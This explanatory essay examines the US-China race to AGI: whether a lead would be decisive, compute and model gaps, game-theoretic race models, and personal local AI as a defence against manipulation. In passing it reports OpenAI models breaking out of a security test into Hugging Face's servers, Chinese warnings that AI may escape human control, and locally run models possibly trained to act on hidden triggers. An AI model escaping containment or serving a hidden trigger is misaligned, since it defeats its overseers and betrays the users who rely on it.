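# The US-China race to AGI: would winning be decisive, and would personal local AI be a defence?

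## What is the AGI race, and what would personal local AI defend against?

The AGI race is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Private companies do most of the building. Many American officials and AI executives believe that whichever country gets there first will be able to dominate the other, and this belief makes the race more than a contest over products. People have talked about an AI race for years, often meaning little more than economic competition. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, says the idea that the winner could dominate became prominent in 2024.

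Some people who worry about that kind of dominance seek a defence other than winning the race. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that individuals should have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. He was replying to a scenario in which one AI takes over the world. This defence rests on quite different premises from the race.

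### The basic terms

An AI that could step into any desk job and learn it the way a new employee does would count as AGI. There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions differ in how much they require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it as a hypothetical system that does at least as well as people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured across ten equally weighted abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 percent on their measure in 2025, with zero for storing long-term memories. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set a higher standard, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks.

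The differences matter for a race because two countries could each claim to have reached AGI under different definitions. They also affect what the winner gets. Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI against the abilities of one educated person, and they warn that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. A chess engine beats every grandmaster but falls well short of this because it can only play chess. A system that outdid the best chemists, generals and negotiators at their own work would be a much better candidate. Much of the argument about the AGI race is really about superintelligence, with AGI as the step just before it. The idea of an intelligence explosion links the two. Once AI can do the research that improves AI, each generation would help build a better one, and progress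 would become very rapid. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one in 2026. A country's lead usually means the time the other country would need to reach the same capability. If the lead is six months, the follower can do in June what the leader could do the previous December.

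An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are published for anyone to download and run. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an example. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. To count as open-source, a model would also need its developer to publish things like the training data and code. Someone who has only the weights can run and modify the model but can't see how it came to behave as it does.

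Personal local AI runs on hardware its user controls and is meant to serve only that user. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin described his own, a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters that runs on a laptop. It can read his email and chat messages but can write to other people only after he confirms. A chatbot app on a phone is usually not local, because the model runs in a company's data centre.

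### First-mover advantage and decisive strategic advantage

A first-mover advantage is a temporary benefit of being first. A company that releases a new kind of product gains customers and revenue until its competitors match it, and a country with the best AI might have a similar advantage for a year or two.

A decisive strategic advantage is much bigger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an actor with "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor may be a state or an AI. It could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single effective decision-maker at the top.

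A country could be richer and better armed than its rival, and likely to win a war, without having a decisive strategic advantage, because winning would bring unacceptable losses or because the other side could still refuse to obey. Mateusz points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted.

The race could end in something between a temporary head start and world domination. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes one such outcome, a self-reinforcing economic lead that grows until the follower can no longer catch up. The follower might end up poorer and weaker without coming under anyone else's rule.

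People often blur these terms. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe a race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". An advantage that is both overwhelming and enduring comes close to a decisive one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats that phrase as equivalent to Bostrom's term, which seems a little hasty, because military superiority can fall well short of world domination. Much of the disagreement about the race is over how far short the winner would fall.

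### The case for racing

Advocates of racing rarely set out their argument step by step. In full, it seems to need five premises:

1. AGI is near, close enough that present decisions affect who builds it first.
2. A rival will build it, whether or not one's own side does.
3. The first builder's lead will last long enough to matter.
4. The lead converts into economic, military or informational power over the other side.
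5. A win by one's own side is safe for one's own side.

If all of these premises hold, restraint seems to help the rival. But Mateusz notes that a rival who sees a country racing will react, perhaps with a crash programme of its own or, in the extreme case, a pre-emptive strike. Advocates of racing must therefore also maintain that it is better than the alternatives even after accounting for those reactions. Most answer with the premise about the rival, arguing that China would race anyway and so American restraint would achieve nothing.

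A lead in AI might give a country economic, military or informational power without the other two. Economic power would come from producing far more than the other side or controlling what it needs. Military power is the ability to defeat or threaten the other side. Informational power is control over what people can read and influence over what they believe.

The best-known statement of the whole case is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. Some months later, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The essay is now out of date in some details, but later versions of the argument mostly keep its structure.

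Aschenbrenner predicted that AGI would arrive around 2027, which was early by the standards of the time. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that forecasts have since shortened quickly, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few thinking it has already arrived.

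Aschenbrenner granted that American laboratories were well ahead in 2024, but he expected China to compete in earnest once its leadership understood what AGI would mean. He saw two ways for it to catch up. The first was to build the infrastructure for the largest training runs, which need enormous amounts of electricity. In a decade, China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. The second was to steal the technology. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could take the key algorithms, or simply the weights of a finished model. With a stolen AI that could do AI research, China could start an intelligence explosion of its own.

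Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead depends on that explosion. Normally, a few months' head start in software matters little. If AI is improving itself, a few months might be the difference between systems roughly as able as people and systems far more able. The leader would then have what amounts to billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, and could develop a century's worth of military technology in less than ten years. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological edge of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could produce a similar gap between great powers.

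He then argued that robots would automate physical labour, growth might reach tens of percent a year, and within a decade at most the leader's economy would be far larger than those of the countries behind it. Its factories could also build more drones and missile interceptors than any rival could. He thought the advantage would probably hold even against nuclear weapons, since better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, and small drones might sabotage them before launch.

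The essay has less on the control of information, and most of that is about a government ruling its own people. A dictator with superintelligence could have loyal AIs assess every citizen for signs of dissent, and could enforce an official version of the truth. The essay has little about one country's AI persuading another country's population to submit, which is the danger a personal AI would have to defend against.

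Aschenbrenner's claim that winning would be safe depended heavily on a long lead. He expected serious trouble controlling superhuman systems, and wanted a long lead partly for that reason. A two-year lead would let a country stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that it could trust what it had built, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for caution. In his account, once an American win was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous systems. The political half of his safety claim rested on his preference for democracies, which he defended by arguing that they can correct their own mistakes.

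### The case for an AI of one's own

Personal local AI is meant to defend against informational power, especially manipulation, which means changing what people believe or do without their fully realising it. The fear is that a single actor will have the strongest AI and use it on everyone. That actor might be a foreign government, a company, one's own government, or an AI that has escaped human control. A very persuasive AI could hold a different conversation with each person and adapt it to their worries and habits, which no propaganda ministry has been able to do. The proposal is to give each person an AI that works for them and checks the information they receive.

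This argument has premises too:

1. The danger is one actor's AI influencing everyone.
2. A person with an AI adviser resists that influence better than a person alone, even if the adviser is somewhat weaker than the AI on the other side.
3. Models good enough for the job reach the public in time, and run on machines that people can get hold of.
4. The adviser really is loyal to its user, and not to its developer, a government or an intruder.
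5. Enough people use one, or at least the people whose decisions matter most.

Running a model locally helps keep it loyal to the user's interests but doesn't guarantee it. The operator of a remote model can read what users send, change how the model behaves or cut off access. A model on the user's own machine has no such operator, but its developer could still have trained it to act in the developer's interest when a hidden trigger appears.

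### What the defence covers and what it leaves alone

Personal local AI bears most directly on the premise that a lead in AI can be converted into power, and only on the informational part of that power. Suppose the leading country uses its AI to persuade the other country's voters that resistance is pointless. A personal AI could point out the false claims and emotional pressure in the messages its owner receives. If the country instead uses its AI to run cheaper factories or track submarines, there is no message for the personal AI to examine. Even against informational power, the defence is only partial, because a personal AI cannot easily supply an article that a censor has blocked.

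Personal local AI does not affect the premises that AGI is near and that a rival will build it. It also does little to remove the motive for racing, because a government that fears a disarming strike has the same reason to hurry whether or not its citizens have loyal AIs.

The defence would work only if the gap between the leader's best model and the models people can run at home stays modest, while the argument for racing assumes that the leader's advantage will last. Both could be true at once, for example if a six-month lead is enough to decide a war but a six-month-old model is still good enough to spot manipulation. But the larger the gap the race argument assumes, the harder it would be for a personal AI to protect its user.

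A loyal personal AI is as useful against manipulation by one's own government or a domestic company as against manipulation by a foreign one. It therefore offers some protection if one's own side wins the race and the winner turns on people in its own country, but it does not help developers keep control of a frontier model. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin lists three conditions for a society to be able to defend itself against a hostile leading AI: that AI must not control the local forces responsible for physical security, be able to hack everyone else's defences at once, or dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence. He proposes personal AI and less centralised media to meet the third condition. The first calls for local control of policing, and the second for much more secure software and hardware.

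## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

The case for racing assumes that China wants AGI too, and would pursue it even if the United States held back. American officials tend to treat this as obvious. But while US politicians talk about winning, the Chinese government mostly talks about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. Chinese AI companies sound much more like American ones, and several say openly that they want AGI.

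### What Washington has said and done

In November 2024, a congressional commission, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. It wanted a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, like the secret wartime one that built the atomic bomb. White House statements since then have been vaguer about the goal.

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and Rendall and colleagues note its stated aim of "global AI dominance". Dominance here is largely about market share. The administration wanted faster data centre construction, wider use of AI by American businesses and agencies, more American open-weight models, and exports of complete American AI systems to allies. A country could do all of this without being first to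 AGI.

American politicians' statements in 2026 did little to clarify what the race was for. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI. Two days later, Senator Jim Banks described an economic, national security and moral race that America must not lose, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*. In September, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and everyone else. By 20 November, he had met Xi Jinping and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

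The United States has done most to hold China back through export controls. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the controls are aimed at advanced AI rather than at semiconductors as such. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. The think tank estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 graphics chips, and it cites estimates that the largest training runs could need millions by 2030.

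The policy has wavered, however. The administration allowed Nvidia, the leading American AI chip company, to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That aim makes sense in a long commercial rivalry, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that a lead of a few months will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues see the looser policy as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as though it were in a race.

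American restrictions tightened again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been getting American help by buying smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes Washington and the American laboratories moving against all three that month.

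### What Beijing has said and done

China's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to bring AI into research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline that set targets for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for full implementation of AI Plus and self-reliance in key technologies such as chips. Officials could meet targets like these with models well short of AGI.

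On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect, which could even threaten human survival. The warning was hardly a one-off, since the journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

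Qing Yuan calls for firm safety limits with room for industry to experiment, and does not ask anyone to slow down. Qing proposes that rival states start by cooperating on uncontroversial matters such as disaster relief and public health, but also blames unnamed countries for wrecking trust through repeated export controls. Zhong Yan (2026) takes a similar position in *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, a July commentary on the same website. Zhong was responding to an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong treats the incident as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety, but adds that refusing to develop AI is not the answer.

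It's unclear how much weight to give the November essay. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says it contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But the essay isn't the only warning of this kind. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that Beijing's latest AI safety framework warns of AI progress that accelerates itself.

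These warnings show that at least some people close to power in China take an intelligence explosion seriously. That belief could make Beijing more cautious, but it could also make Beijing more interested in achieving superintelligence, since it has had both effects in the United States.

### Who says there is a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In April 2026 he followed it with *When the Chips Are Down*, written with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, about technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the supposed race. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, made a related case in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), whose subtitle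 refers to no winners and many losers.

Rendall and colleagues draw on all three works and find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They think some people promoting the race story probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat. They compare the technology industry to earlier lobbies that exaggerated foreign dangers and had privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation.

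AI companies benefit from the belief that China is about to overtake the United States, because it makes regulation look reckless and public money for data centres look like defence spending. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would benefit Meta. Even warnings about safety can serve these companies' interests. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warning about losing control of AI seriously, but cautions against using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

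None of this shows that the story is false. A company can profit from saying something true, and Chinese officials have their own reasons to present their programme as peaceful and practical. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh granting that AI might at some point let the leader keep and extend its advantage indefinitely. He accepts that a race for such an advantage is possible, but disputes the claim that China is already in one.

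Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Those Americans would then appear to have been right all along.

### Chinese companies do want AGI

The critique applies less well to companies. DeepSeek, whose models did much to convince Americans that China was close behind, says its mission is to unravel the mystery of AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI his company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The last two examples are from jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese AI companies are now "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect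 AI to match people but do not yet take seriously the idea of AI far beyond people.

If that impression is right, it matters a lot, because the arguments for a decisive strategic advantage mostly rely on superintelligence. A company that expects AGI to be an extremely useful product will try to build it quickly, but has no reason to think that the first to build it will rule the world. However, the impression is one observer's reading of a few public remarks, and Alibaba doesn't fit it well. Attitudes in American laboratories have also changed quickly in the past.

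It seems fairly safe to assume that a group of Chinese companies will build AGI, but the evidence that the Chinese state is running a crash programme for superintelligence is much weaker. A secret programme would leave little public evidence, but it would still need a very large number of chips, which are hard to hide and hard for China to get. Beijing can also advance its companies' ambitions without sharing them. Cheap electricity and support for domestic chipmaking help DeepSeek whether officials have superintelligence in mind or more ordinary uses, such as hospital paperwork.

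### Winning by deployment

Jan Krikke, in Asia Times, argues that the United States has organised its strategy around something it can't define or measure. He expects AI to develop like electricity, which nobody owned and which brought the most benefit to the countries that applied it best. China, he writes, has concentrated on putting AI into manufacturing, logistics, city management and schools. He fears the United States will produce the world's most advanced models and then fail to make much use of them. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon. He does not expect Beijing to slow down because Washington is frightened of its own laboratories.

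On this view, a country wins by getting more out of AI than its rival and by having other countries build on its technology. The competition has no end point, so a country could recover from a bad year. The country with the second-best models could come out ahead if its factories used them more. Much of the American action plan is compatible with this view. The two governments compete directly for foreign customers and over technical standards, even if only one of them talks about dominance.

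Open-weight models are central to China's side of that competition. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, points out that three leading Chinese models of the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, were all open-weight. The models are free to users who follow the licences, and Zhou puts the price of access through the developer at a fraction of that for comparable American models. A ministry in a poorer country can build its services on such a model without an American company's permission. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks cheap Chinese AI might beat slightly better American AI across much of the world and spread Chinese political values.

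This strategy also makes personal local AI possible at present, or at least much better than it would otherwise be. The model on Buterin's laptop came from Alibaba. As a defence against a dominant AI power, local AI therefore depends partly on the commercial choices of companies in China, which might itself become that power. Some open-weight models are also too large for a personal machine. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times as many as Buterin's model.

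Deployment may not decide the contest. China may be concentrating on use because it is short of chips and can't easily lead at the frontier. China's price advantage has also shrunk. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *Chinese Models All Fall Out of the Top Ten* (2026), compared costs per task on tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at a cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. A model with a low price per word can still cost more per task if it needs far more words to finish.

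A more basic problem with the comparison to electricity is that AI can help with the research that improves it. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own model, Claude, has risen from less than 1 percent to 26 percent. If that continues, the quality of the best model could matter more than how widely a country uses the second-best one. Writing in June 2026, Drexel discounted this possibility, partly because he found many optimistic researchers growing sceptical of a sudden takeoff. That reason looks weaker now. His other reason is that Chinese laboratories trail by only months, which is too small a gap for either side to pull far ahead.

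### How far behind is China?

Two independent groups put the lag in cyber capabilities at about half a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. In July 2026 it estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it finds the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, performed about as well on three simulated networks as a model Anthropic released in June. For the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier.

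These gaps are between open and closed models, but they are a fair guide to the gap between the countries because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Forecasts for the overall gap have varied more. In July, when Kimi K3 came out, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks". By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) discussed a lag of up to nine months.

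China's position looks worse when measured in test points. Huxiu reports that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 4 points on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026. By December the gap was 18 points, with MiniMax-M4 at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, and no Chinese model was in the top ten.

China is much further behind in hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and calculated how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. The four buildings that seemed to be for AI had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside the three buildings already running.

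Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger's computing power is equivalent to roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much as the central estimate, and about eight times as much as the top of the range. Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

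At the national level, the United States also has a large lead over China in AI computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, mainly because export controls limit its access to the manufacturing technology it needs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte.

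### Why the measures disagree

A lag of about half a year may be compatible with a fourteenfold gap between data centres partly because the same lag can mean a small or a large difference in ability. If progress doubles in speed, a follower that stays six months behind will have a model that trails the leader's by twice as much. Something like this seems to have happened in hacking. AISI says that in the spring of 2026 two American models made some of the largest jumps it had seen. In July, US and UK government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That same month, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. For a military planner, the difference in scores may matter more than the lag.

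The size of the gap also depends on the test. In Zhou's account, Kimi K3 came fourth overall on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of a recent Anthropic model, in the same summer that it scored poorly at hacking. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index. Huxiu says that non-public questions now carry 60 percent of the weight, and complex tasks for AI agents 55 percent. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, and Chinese models did worse at research and software engineering. The new test therefore explains part of the gap's growth from 4 points to 18, but not all of it, because Huxiu attributes the last 6 points to just over a month when the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

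The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends partly on release dates. It would have looked small just after Kimi K3 appeared and larger after the next American release. Comparing only public models may also understate the American lead. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was more capable than OpenAI's flagship, and OpenAI had not yet released it.

Hardware is also hard to compare. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States and 24 in China, a much smaller gap than the one in AI chips. But these figures cover all data centres, not just those used for AI, and a megawatt in China supports less AI computing because Huawei's chips are less efficient. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes plentiful electricity as China's one advantage.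 It can partly make up for the less efficient chips, but only if China has chips to power.

Chinese companies also use a lot of computing power outside China, which a count of Chinese data centres would miss. ServerNews's *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026) estimates that they are renting the equivalent of about one million H100s abroad in 2026, roughly twelve times Horinger's capacity, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Smuggled chips add to China's computing power too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

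Even after these corrections, the United States has far more compute, but Chinese models are closer to American ones than that would suggest. Following takes fewer resources than leading, partly because a follower can copy. Beyond training one good model, compute also determines how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many people and businesses can use the result at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this point, predicting that China would match American models within the year but that America's larger stock of chips would remain a major advantage in transforming the economy. This counts against the view that China can win on deployment, since deployment also needs chips.

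The restrictions of November 2026 may show how much American hardware and models were helping Chinese developers. If rented chips and distillation kept those developers within half a year of the frontier, their lag should grow during 2027. If it stays about the same, their own engineering probably contributed more than US officials assumed, and export controls will have delayed them less than supporters hoped.

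## Why would a country speed up when it thinks speed is dangerous?

The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warns that AI could escape human control, and President Trump has talked about joint guardrails, but both countries keep building AI. Tan's *The Suicide Region* treats this as a puzzle, because standard investment theory predicts that people will delay a very uncertain project.

Governments may not believe the warnings, but even one that fully believes them could still speed up if it thought holding back alone would be worse. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that reasoning holds. Its models here are very simple and most of their numbers are invented, so they can't predict what the US or China will do. They are more useful for finding which beliefs lead to a race and which would let both sides stop.

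### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rival feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a classic account of it in 1978. Suppose a country enlarges its army because it fears invasion. Its neighbour can't be sure what the bigger army is for, so it enlarges its own. Both end up poorer and no safer, though neither wanted a war.

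The problem is worst when the means of attack and defence look alike, and with AI they often do. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to fix can also find flaws in a rival's. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Americans might well see the same models as protection against Chinese hackers.

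This explains why a state might arm against a rival that means no harm, but not yet why it would rush to build something that might harm the state itself.

### RAND's game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add that danger to the picture. In their game for RAND, two countries choose at the same moment how to develop AGI. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate, which means taking resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will get there first. The rules are:

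- The country that comes first receives A.
- The other country receives B, which is smaller but still positive, because it can eventually use the technology too.
- If either country accelerates, both lose c. This shared cost stands for things like loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.
- If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

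If a country's rival is cautious, accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The better chance adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, but accelerating also subtracts c. So the country gains by accelerating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff in each of the four outcomes, first with a shared cost below 16, then with one above 16. The rival's payoffs mirror these.

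| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Cautious | 66 | 51 |
| Cautious | Accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 35 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but who would both do better if both stayed silent.

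When c is 25, a country that abandons mutual caution lowers its payoff from 60 to 51, so neither country has a reason to accelerate alone. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, since it gets 35 by racing and only 19 by staying cautious. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

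### The size of the prize

A, B and c are beliefs, and a government acts on what it thinks winning is worth. A government that believes the winner will dominate is therefore more likely to race, even if that belief is false. Suppose advisers persuade both governments that AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage, and A rises from 100 to 200 while everything else stays the same. The gain from accelerating is now 36, so a shared cost of 25 no longer keeps restraint stable. A country that races alone expects 121, compared with 110 if both hold back.

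However, a bigger prize probably brings more danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, with higher risks of great power war and loss of control. If the belief that doubled A also doubled c to 50, restraint would be stable again. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the cost as independent, and list this as a limitation of their model.

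The most important problem with the case for racing, it seems to me, is that its advocates have to believe AGI is powerful enough to overwhelm a great power, yet safe enough that the benefit of winning outweighs the risk of hurrying. Aschenbrenner answered that a long lead would leave time for caution, but a long lead is hard to count on when the follower is about half a year behind.

### Why matching a racer always looks best

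In RAND's game, a country whose rival is racing does better by racing too, however great the danger. It gets 44 − c if it stays cautious and 60 − c if it races, where c is the loss that racing causes. Racing is better by 16 whether c is 10 or 10,000, because the rival's racing already causes the whole loss.

That result depends on the odd assumption that both countries lose c even when the cautious one builds the AGI. Suppose instead that they lose c only if a country that accelerated builds it first. A lone racer does so 70 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.7c. With two racers it is the full c. Joining the race still gains 16, but now it also adds 0.3c to the expected loss, so staying cautious is the better reply to a racer once c is above about 53. At c = 60, for example, the cautious country expects 2 and a country that matches its rival expects 0. The same change makes racing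 alone a little more tempting, so the dilemma now lasts until c reaches about 23.

The game could also turn into chicken, in which each country wants to race only if the other doesn't. This happens if the first country to race adds less than 16 to the expected loss and the second adds more than 16.

Anyone who argues for racing because the other country will race anyway therefore also needs to show that a second racer adds little danger. How much danger it adds depends on how racing affects safety work and the risk of war.

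### When the countries can respond to each other

Real countries choose more than once, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round has a fixed probability p that it does not arrive. Until it does, both countries gain something from ordinary progress in AI.

In the simplest version, each country picks a pace and sticks to it. Mutual caution is then stable if

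(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

Here C is what a country earns per round when both are cautious, and F is what it earns by accelerating against a cautious rival. In the example with c = 10, the bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, C has to exceed F by only about 0.7, but if the chance is 50 percent, the gap has to be 6. Either way, a country has to earn more when both are cautious than it would by accelerating. That might happen if racing led to accidents or unreliable products, but at the moment the developer with the strongest model tends to win customers.

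Threats work better. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose all interim earnings are equal, so that only the threat affects the choice. A country that breaks the deal gets its advantage of 16 only if AGI arrives before the other side responds, but it brings on the loss of 10 either way. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in that round, the expected gain is only 3.2. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance is above 62.5 percent. Below that, restraint can last, even though the same payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma when the game is played once.

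A round here is roughly the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to react. The shorter the round, the less a country can gain by cheating. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time is left to punish cheating. If both sides in a prisoner's dilemma knew exactly which round would be the last, neither would cooperate in it, because cheating could no longer be punished. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

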